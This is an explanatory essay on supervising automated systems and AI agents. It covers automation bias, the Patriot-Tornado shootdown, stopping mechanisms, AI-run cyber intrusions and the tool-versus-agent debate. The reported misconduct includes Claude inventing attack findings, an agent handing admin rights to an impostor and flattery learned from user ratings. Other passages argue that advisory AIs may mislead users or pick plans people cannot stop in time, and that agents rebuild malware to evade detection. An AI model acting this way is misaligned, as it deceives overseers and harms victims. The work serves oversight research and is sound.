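She recommended giving operators alarms and designing automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. A process should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. If a process can fail within seconds and has no reliable automatic response, nobody should build it unless they can accept the consequences of failure. The company could follow some of this advice by having the clerk prepare one day's payments by hand each week.

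Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments and on industrial plants from more than 40 years ago, so her half-hour limit may not apply exactly to an accounts office. She also thought people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, criticising engineers for treating variation in how people work as a defect when training, procedures and automation all depend on people's ability to adapt. For example, a clerk who phones a supplier on a hunch may catch a fraud that no written procedure covers.

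### Automation bias

Even an attentive person may give a machine's answer too much weight, which psychologists call **automation bias**. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

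Studies of medical decisions have found the same tendency. A blog post, tianpan.co's *Approval Fatigue* (2026), reports that clinicians accepted roughly 6% to 11% of bad AI suggestions, and that in one pathology experiment AI advice overturned 7% of initially correct judgements. These figures are second-hand and come from particular tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

If reviewers reject most bad requests, whether that is enough depends on the harm the others could do. Suppose a reviewer accepts one bad request in ten, and a thief makes 20 requests for $1,000 each. The thief would get $2,000 on average, but the 18 or so refusals would probably alert the company. If a single accepted request could delete a hospital's patient records, refusing 18 out of 20 would not be enough.

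Reviewers may approve requests more readily when bad ones are rare. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University warns that people who check an AI system every day and find nothing wrong will "tune out". But telling reviewers to be more suspicious creates another risk. Perez notes that people can distrust an algorithm that is right, and a clerk who blocks genuine payments can leave suppliers unpaid.

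### The Patriot and the Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The official British account, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry.

The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight towards them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

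The crew were paying attention and had the authority to hold fire. They lacked good information:

- The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
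- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic.

The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped, but perhaps only by giving the computer time to correct its own error.

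The crew had followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that a US investigation found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline. A different crew with equally good training would therefore probably not have saved the Tornado.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. Patriot batteries had fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three people. The board described the system's operation as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

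When friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles, even a very accurate system can produce many false alarms. Suppose a system encounters nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights. If it recognises every missile but mistakes one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it raises 50 alarms, of which 41 are false. An operator who has heard that the system is 99.9% accurate with aircraft might trust every alarm.

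The board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that an Army Research Laboratory team had made a similar recommendation and had also asked how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. Neither group treated a person at the controls as sufficient. The automation also had benefits. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

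### How people supervise AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue". A careful person would also approve most harmless requests, so the 93% does not show that users are careless. The share of harmful requests that users accept would be a more useful figure.

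Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median lasts about 45 seconds.)

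Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by monitoring and stepping in rather than approving each action. The figures fit that explanation, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The interruptions also don't show how often people prevent damage. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

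The study also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude itself classified the actions:

| Measure | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The same, for the simplest tasks | 87% |
| The same, for highly complex tasks | 67% |
| The action appeared impossible to undo | 0.8% |

The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes concluded that a person was involved when no one was. They also fall as tasks get more complex, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical.

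The 0.8% is reassuring, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test work before releasing it and restore an earlier version. Anthropic also had to judge each action in isolation. Each of the 12 cleaning payments might look recoverable on its own, but nobody will ask for the money back unless someone notices the pattern.

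Some oversight now starts with the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they are little help when a convincing fake invoice has left it confident.

Companies are also reducing how often agents ask for permission. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, reports that when software reviews the agent's actions first, users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. People might read each request more carefully if there are fewer of them, but they then depend on the software to pass on the right ones.

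### The case for established controls

Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. It sells these agents and benefits if they are convenient, but Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect that a person who must approve everything will either start approving actions without checking them or lose to a faster, less safe competitor.

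Narayanan and Kapoor remain optimistic because they see approval of every action as only one extreme form of control. Organisations can also audit a system before using it and at regular intervals afterwards, monitor it, and call in a person when it behaves unexpectedly. They can borrow methods from safety engineering and computer security, such as limited permissions, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that narrow automatic tools in nuclear reactors already handle the parts that need superhuman speed, while people control the reactor as a whole.

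The company could apply this by having its bank hold every payment to a new recipient for three days. An auditor could then visit a sample of suppliers. The strongest point in the optimistic case is that neither check requires anyone to be smarter than the AI model. The hold would have given someone time to ask about the cleaners before the first payment went out.

Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will push companies towards such controls, with regulation filling the gaps. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause these results, although a handful of companies is too little evidence to settle the question. They exclude military AI, so the Patriot case does not directly contradict them. The larger uncertainty is whether ordinary companies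 will install these controls before an expensive failure, and whether anyone will use them when they are needed.

### Who can stop an agent

People may not use a stop button even when it is in plain sight. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing after he fell. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the marked emergency button. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to argue that stopping a machine is a social and legal practice as well as a technical one. After the February accident, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

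Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system: what people can physically or technically stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. On an escalator, anyone can see the danger and may press the stop button. With the payment program, the clerk may suspect fraud but lack permission to suspend payments, while the finance director has permission but never sees the invoices.

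Perez had two AI models classify about 1,400 reports from a public database of AI incidents, and resolved their disagreements by rules set in advance. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. In 340 of those cases, a way to stop it was available but unused, and in the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority to do so was missing.

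Legal or institutional authority was the missing part in 506 of the 632 cases. In 30 of the 35 cases involving AI agents, the missing part was instead the technical means. But most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about an AI model that pays bills.

The 80% figure is also uncertain, so the study is better evidence that stopping often fails than of exactly how often it fails. The database collects things that went wrong, and people are less likely to report a harm that somebody prevented. The two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of cases before Perez resolved their disagreements. He also counted harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, which raised the legal share.

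Perez found few binding rules to fill the gap. Of 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, seven contained a binding requirement about stopping a system, and only three of those provided a way to stop one in operation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for a stop button or similar procedure in high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to use it.

The company can stop its own payment program without a new law. Perez himself points out that an AI model's output does nothing until ordinary software carries it out, so someone can halt the system by cancelling a password or closing an account, whatever the model writes. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that familiar controls still work.

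Stopping the harm is harder when several organisations each control part of the system. The AI provider can cut off the model, the company can cancel the program's password, and the bank can freeze the account. If only the provider acts, payments that the model has already scheduled may still go out. A supplier that notices someone impersonating it can't stop anything itself and has to persuade one of the others to act.

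Letting more people stop the system creates a different risk. In one case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The company therefore has to check who is giving a stop order, and do so quickly enough that the order doesn't come too late. It also has to decide who takes the blame for a false alarm. A clerk who suspends payments on payday may leave the whole staff without wages, and a clerk who expects to be punished for that may wait for more proof while the payments continue.

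## Computer intrusions run by AI with ordinary software

Spies and criminals now use AI models to run ordinary security software against other people's computers. These intrusions test all four premises together: the software has no aims, an AI chooses many of the commands, the commands come fast, and defenders are trying to keep the intruders out. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security products, so it needs careful reading.

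### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into computer networks, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

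The operators connected Claude to the kind of software that security staff use to test their company's defences, such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of it was standard and freely available. People chose the targets, and Claude then examined each network, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data it found, often for several organisations at once. At its busiest, it made several requests a second. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

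The operators kept three decisions for themselves: when to move from examining a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and what to take. Anthropic gave typical times for two stretches of work:

| Task | Claude's work | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Searching a database and sorting its contents | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

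The operators therefore spent about one minute for every 18 to 30 minutes that Claude worked. If no two reviews fell at the same time, one person could supervise roughly 20 such tasks at once. Humans oversaw the campaign throughout, but they were the attackers, so their approval did not protect the victims.

When directing the attacks, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

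Anthropic's main conclusion was that the ability to attack networks comes increasingly from "orchestration of commodity resources". The attackers wrote some software of their own, but mostly to connect Claude to existing tools.

Several security experts were unconvinced. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the internet addresses and other traces that let defenders check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. He also thought existing defences would probably detect the freely available tools. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else could.

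The complaint about missing evidence was fair. Anthropic named no victims, and it based the 80% to 90% estimate on request volumes and patterns of activity without publishing the calculation. The estimate also doesn't measure how important each part of the work was, since choosing the target may take a minute and matter more than hours of scanning. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, because it sells Claude and used the report to recommend AI for defence. However, it also admitted that Claude had invented findings, which reflects badly on the product.

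### What changed by September 2026

Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several groups, and some of its findings matched what Microsoft and others had reported. Outsiders still can't check most of what it observed inside Claude accounts.

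The biggest change was that criminals and lone activists had also begun using the arrangement that Anthropic had attributed to a state-sponsored group in 2025, partly because anyone could now download much of the connecting software. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. That success rate is much higher than the 2025 group's, although small political websites are usually easier targets than large technology companies.

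People also became less involved, and some operations ran against several victims for hours or days with very little supervision. In one theft that reached the accounts of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, AI agents did nearly all the work, but people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic warned that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step.

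The attackers used Anthropic's strongest models in only one of these cases, which involved copying a model's abilities rather than breaking into anything. The intrusions therefore show what attackers could do with directing models some way below the best available.

### The visitor to Amazon's decoy server

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, runs tens of thousands of decoy computers to study attackers. It had disguised one as an MCP server and given it invented tools that appeared to fetch passwords and run commands. In December 2026, AWS published what one visitor had done there, and Sugue (2026), in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target*, gave this sequence:

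1. The visitor asked for a list of the tools.
2. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, it had picked out and used a tool that supplied fake cloud credentials.
3. Within 10 seconds, it tested the credentials.
4. Over 12.7 minutes, it carried out 94 actions without a syntax error. It tried to secure continued access, mapped the storage and user accounts, and tried five ways of taking out data, changing method when one failed.

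AWS had "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent, partly because of the timing of its actions. About a quarter of them came less than half a second apart, and the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, coincided with changes of tactic, according to Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*. AWS argued that a person would have needed much longer to understand tools they had never seen, and that an ordinary script could not have used them.

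*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AWS accepted that a carefully written script could be as fast. Attacks on other decoys also show that speed alone is weak evidence that an AI is running an attack. In August 2026, a thief took 17 sets of fake credentials from a decoy run by two independent researchers and tried to use them within ten seconds. One of the researchers, hrbrmstr (2026), found in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* that the thief was running a single script.

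A script could also have found the right tool on Amazon's decoy by searching the descriptions for the word "credentials". The changes of method after each failure are better evidence of an AI, though a script can contain a list of alternatives. The long pauses could come from an AI working out its next move or a person choosing which script to run. "Moderate confidence" therefore seems about right.

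The visitor also faced no real defences, because AWS had built the decoy to attract attackers and left the credentials as bait. The episode is evidence of how quickly an intruder can act and adapt, but not of how often it would succeed.

### What the intruders gained from authority and planning

These cases fit well with the premise that damage depends on authority. Most of the data thefts that Anthropic linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters began with stolen credentials, much like the last stage of the Binance theft. When one gang broke into a software provider, it could extract data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. This was possible because the provider's systems had access to all of them, and the gang's software was no more capable than it would have been against a single victim.

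The cases also complicate this premise, because an intruder can use a little authority to get more. In one attack, criminals started with an access token stolen from a single developer and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anyone judging the danger by the token's initial permissions would have badly underestimated it.

The best evidence for the premise about planning comes from a test by researchers with no product to sell. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an AI agent with standard security software has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, across many connected computers.

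Folkerts and colleagues gave successive models the same 32-step task and computing budget. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8, and its best run on a larger budget reached 22. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. The simulated company did not become easier to attack, so most of the gain came from the model directing the attack.

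However, nobody was defending the simulated network, so an agent could set off any number of alarms without consequences. These scores therefore probably overstate what the same models would achieve against an alert company.

Quick feedback from a network can also expose invented findings, like those Claude reported in 2025. By 2026, one criminal had a system that retested each reported finding and kept only those that gave working access, which replaced much of the checking people had done the year before.

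### How fast the attacks were

Published times vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

| Intrusion | Time | Evidence that an AI directed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion, November 2025 | Under 10 minutes from first access to administrator rights | Inferred from several signs |
| Amazon's decoy server | 12.7 minutes for 94 actions | Moderate confidence |
| Theft starting from one developer's token | About 3 hours to full control | Anthropic saw the criminals using Claude |
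| Cloud attack by one person, reported in July 2026 | 72 hours | Investigators' conclusion |
| Intrusion using the tool CyberStrikeAI | 16 days | Investigators' conclusion |

The first of these comes from the security company Sysdig. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Sygnia, another security company, estimated that the work in the fourth would normally have taken weeks.

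The last case had both the fastest burst of commands and the longest operation. The security company Elastic reported in *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* that the intruder sent 56 commands in 141 milliseconds, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. That is too fast for a language model to have considered each one, so a program must have sent them as a batch. But the whole operation involved four accounts and lasted 16 days, which gave defenders far more time than the speed of the burst suggests.

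At the other extreme, the visitor to Amazon's decoy needed less than the 16 minutes the company took to stop its payment program. People who read and discuss an alert before acting will often be too late to stop an attack that fast, even if they all do their jobs well.

Joe Lin, who runs a company that carries out hacking operations for the US government, said that attackers who move very fast also give up stealth and depth (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). An intruder who wants to stay hidden for months may have to work slowly enough to give people time to respond, if they are looking.

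### Tools, director or weak defences

Lin was talking about Artex, an attack program that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 as a tool for defenders. It has no AI model of its own and uses models from elsewhere. It mostly tries known flaws that the victim has not fixed. US officials told The New York Times that hackers linked to China had probably used it against systems of the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, although it was unclear how serious the breaches were. Constantin reports that Artex's developer withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate.

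If the attackers lost their scanners and password crackers, they could download others, and a capable model could write some itself. So these particular tools added little, although the attackers needed tools of some kind.

Skilled people could have carried out most of these attacks without the AI, but against fewer victims at a time. AWS reported that, in early 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills used several commercial AI services to break into large numbers of FortiGate devices, which protect company networks. The AI mainly increased the number of devices the criminal could break into. Arete, a company that helps victims of cyberattacks, concluded more cautiously from the same campaign that AI improves efficiency but does not replace technical skill.

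The software that connects a model to its tools may matter as much as the model. Anthropic later gave the 2025 espionage campaign its maximum risk score of 100. The system the operators had built to link one stage to the next stood out, though they had not used an unusual number of techniques.

Weak defences explain why particular victims were breached. The FortiGate campaign relied on exposed management pages and weak passwords without multi-factor authentication, and did not exploit any flaw in the devices' software. The intruder in Sysdig's case found working credentials in storage that the victim had left open to the public. Many of the attacks would have failed at the first step, however capable the AI, if these organisations had followed standard security advice.

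That is encouraging, but it may not last if attackers use AI to find flaws that suppliers do not know about, since companies cannot install fixes for them. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that hackers had used a language model to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Google disrupted the operation before it did any damage. Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose automated research on network equipment turned up more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month.

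Even careful companies now have less time to secure a new server before someone tries to exploit it. In 2024, a new AWS decoy that imitated AI software typically ran for 19.5 hours before the first attempt to exploit it. In 2026, Sugue reported, the median was 107 minutes and the fastest attempt came after 87 seconds. Most of those attempts may come from simple scanners that don't use AI, but they still endanger a server that an administrator connects on Friday and plans to secure on Monday.

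### What automated defence achieved

Defenders have automated as well. AWS says it uses what it learns from its decoys to block malicious scanning without waiting for a person. Its *Building AI defenses at scale* reports that AI cut the time AWS engineers spend analysing security logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes, and that the company blocked more than 300 million attempts to maliciously encrypt customers' files in 2025.

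These figures come from AWS itself and don't include how many attempts succeeded, which would be the most useful number. The seven minutes cover only the analysis, and a person or program still has to stop the attack.

A laboratory test by Tracebit (2026) came closer to measuring results. Tracebit sells decoys, so it had a reason to want them to work. It let an AI agent attack a network with and without several kinds of decoy:

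| Average per run | Without decoys | With combined decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Cost of running the model | $5.55 | $21.77 |
| Objectives reached | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The decoys more than halved the attacker's success, and some agents abandoned real targets because they took them for traps. Each objective cost about $20 instead of $2.30, which is still trivial for a criminal. The delay helped defenders more, because a company that needs 16 minutes to respond would be too late without decoys but would have more than an hour to spare with them. A decoy can also raise the alarm itself, as hrbrmstr's fake credentials did whenever a thief tried to use them.

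Attackers can automate their response to defences. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if any did, rebuild it until they didn't. Anthropic thinks such attackers could, at least in theory, get past new detection methods faster than defenders introduce them. But rebuilding a program only helps against defences that rely on recognising it, not against limited permissions.

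Another possible defence is to cut off the attacker's access to the AI. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, but many of the intrusions in the table above took far less time. Criminals have since made this defence harder by stealing other companies' access to AI models. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers.

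Most of the roughly 30 targets in 2025 seem to have kept the attackers out, though some attacks may have failed because of Claude's mistakes. A criminal later tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and none worked. The premise that safeguards fail is therefore true in many cases but not all, and victims get more attention than organisations where nothing happened.

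### From networks to machinery

Nearly all the harm in these cases was theft of data. Some of the same methods would work against physical equipment, because computers control so much of it. After ShinyHunters criminals broke into an energy company, they claimed they could change the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If so, the methods that gave them access to data also gave them control of physical devices. But this was the criminals' own claim, and a working circuit breaker would limit what they could do with any one charger.

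A hacked device can also contribute to physical harm without moving anything. AWS cites Israeli authorities who reported that Iranian forces used hacked security cameras to adjust missile targeting. The cameras could only supply pictures, and the destruction came from missiles Iran already had.

Some of what makes an AI effective on a network is missing from most physical work. On a network, a failed login has almost no consequences, the result arrives at once, and the same software works against thousands of victims. Industrial equipment differs from site to site, a wrong command may trip a safety device that shuts everything down, and a burnt-out pump can't be used for another attempt. Folkerts and colleagues also built a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models of February 2026 completed fewer than two steps on average. That result is ten months old,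 a long time in this field, so it is weaker evidence that moving from networks to machinery is still hard than that it was hard then.

In December 2015, human hackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They used the software to open circuit breakers, as it was designed to do. The hackers had spent months preparing, and an AI might do that much faster. The companies restored power within hours by sending staff to close the breakers by hand. This worked because the equipment was mostly intact and the staff still knew how to run it without the computers.

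## The debate over tool AI and agent AI

In the intrusions of 2025 and 2026, AI models sent commands directly to attack software, but the same models could have printed the commands for a person to type. In 2011 and 2012, Holden Karnofsky argued that leaving that step to a person could make even an extremely powerful AI much safer. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of AI more intelligent than people.

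### Karnofsky's distinction

Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ask for another or ignore it. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could operate the same way.

He wrote a short program to show how, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's warnings seriously. The program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) works roughly like this:

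1. Work out what the user wants and turn it into a way of scoring outcomes.
2. Take each possible action and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the outcome, and remember the action if it beats the best so far.
4. Report the best action to the user.

An agent would run the first three steps in the same way, but in the fourth it would carry out the action.

Suppose the company's AI model compares ways to pay the month's bills and finds that paying the oldest first would save the most in late fees. As a tool AI, it shows the clerk this plan and the expected saving. As an agent, it sends the commands to the payment program. The agent does the same calculation, so it is no more intelligent than the tool, but it has authority over the money.

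Karnofsky's "tool" could be far more intelligent than any person, and he imagined it designing superweapons or curing every disease. It resembles a directing system that may only give advice, and is almost the opposite of the payment program, which can move money but cannot plan anything.

Karnofsky published the argument in May 2012, in a long critique of the institute. In the text, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". His main reason was that nearly all existing software could run as a tool. For example, Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking one. If so, programmers could leave out the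 instruction to act.

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick its user, since nothing in it would reward trickery. He called it a "category error" to describe the program as wanting something, a phrase Andreessen applied to AI in general 11 years later. Karnofsky's tool therefore differed from what the institute called an "oracle", an AI that has its own goals but that people confine to answering questions.

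He had replies to three objections:

- Some people thought a tool would have to act in order to collect data. Karnofsky answered that it could recommend what to collect and leave the collecting to people.
- Others expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote itself and became an agent on the way. He thought programmers could stop such a process after a set number of rounds and keep the result as a tool.
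- Others expected someone to build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that such a person would ignore safety research too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents.

The last reply is a large concession. If the world needs security measures against agents, then people may build agents even if a safer design exists.

In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky called tool AI "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried about someone using it to take control of the world. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks by other people.

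### Adding the last step

Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to turn the tool into an agent by adding a loop that repeatedly queried it for the best action and carried that action out. In his example, the loop queried the tool for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He doubted that a program limited to sending data would accomplish as much as a healthy person with plenty of money. His doubt was about the loop's authority, not the difficulty of writing it. The payment program's daily cap would restrict such a loop in the same way, however good its plan.

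Karnofsky also doubted that many people would want to add the step. Google Maps would drive a car only if someone connected the two, and he wrote that doing so was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Waymo now sells rides in driverless cars, so the idea clearly was tempting, though he was right that it wasn't easy, since driving takes much more than knowing the route. For the payment program, the step is also easy, because the program already accepts commands from other software.

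### Whether advice alone is safe

Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that "report the best action" is easy to say in English but hard to program. People can understand a route on a map, but if an AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm that by reading the sequence. The AI has to explain its recommendation, and a programmer has to define what makes an explanation good.

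The obvious ways to score an AI can fail. An AI scored on how accurately users understand what will happen might prefer a bad outcome that is easy to predict. An AI scored on how well things turn out might tell users something false if believing it would lead them to act as the AI had planned.

Yudkowsky also thought most of the difficulty was hidden in the program's earlier steps. Even Google Maps does not examine every possible route, and an AI solving harder problems would have to choose which possibilities to consider or invent new ways to search. He gave the example of Rubik's Cube, where researchers needed about 30 years and new algorithms to show how to solve any position in 20 moves or fewer. An AI that outdid them would have to be capable of original research, which is much more than filling in a list of scores.

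In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, discussed the problem of getting an AI to explain its plans to a user. A superintelligent AI's plan might consist of many small actions, such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician. The user could not see where these actions led and would have to rely on the AI's summary. Armstrong concluded that writing a good summary was nearly the whole problem.

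Armstrong added that a plan carried out by people works only if they don't abandon it. If a plan required its users to kill people one by one, they would realise what was happening after the first deaths and stop. A tool AI looking for effective plans would therefore favour those that people would not want to stop until it was too late. He judged a tool AI slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

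This argument assumes that the AI scores a plan partly by whether people will follow it, which programmers may be able to avoid. Suppose an AI adviser has two plans for cutting the company's costs:

| | Saving if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Average saving from giving the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $100,000 | 20% | $20,000 |
| Plan B | $60,000 | 90% | $54,000 |

An adviser scored on the average saving (the last column) will recommend plan B. It could score even higher by describing plan A misleadingly, because raising the chance of acceptance to 90% would raise the average saving to $90,000. An adviser scored on the saving if the plan is followed (the first column) will recommend plan A and gains nothing from persuasion. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished between scoring advice on its actual results and scoring it on the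 results it would have if someone followed it. But Drexler also warned in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that competition might favour appealing advice anyway, if developers succeed by attracting users.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The problem arose in ordinary conversation, where the model was only giving answers. Training had rewarded answers that people liked, so the model didn't need a plan to manipulate anyone.

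In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a tool AI might find a plan that met the user's stated criteria in a way the user never intended. A sophisticated enough search for plans might also start to behave like an agent, for example by acquiring more computers to help it search. According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom saw some advantages in an oracle, since it would be easy to confine and its answers to some mathematical problems would be easy to check. But he also warned, as Karnofsky had, that an oracle would give its operator immense power even if it worked perfectly.

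### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argued that agents would outcompete even a perfectly safe tool AI because they would be more useful and more intelligent.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a person's work takes up a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes s times faster, then:

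overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose the company's AI model takes one minute to process an invoice and the clerk takes another minute to approve the payment, so h is 0.5. Making the model ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and even an instantaneous model would only double the speed. But if the company installs the faster model and also removes the clerk, each invoice takes six seconds, which is 20 times faster. The company therefore gains more from removing the clerk as the model improves.

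People who direct a tool may also stop adding anything useful. In the 2005 chess tournament that Kasparov described, people still won by directing computers skilfully. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, teams of people and computers were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move. People still helped to prepare openings, but they had become a weakness during the game.

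The pressure varies by business. A trading firm that waits a minute for approval may miss the trade. By skipping approval, a company with 400 invoices a month would save less than seven hours of the clerk's time, which may not be worth the risk of undetected fraud. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of extreme losses could slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

Gwern's second argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem or which experiment to run will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of data. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then played against itself, met positions that had never come up in human games, and became better than any person. He adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by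 choosing only to communicate, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as the tool.

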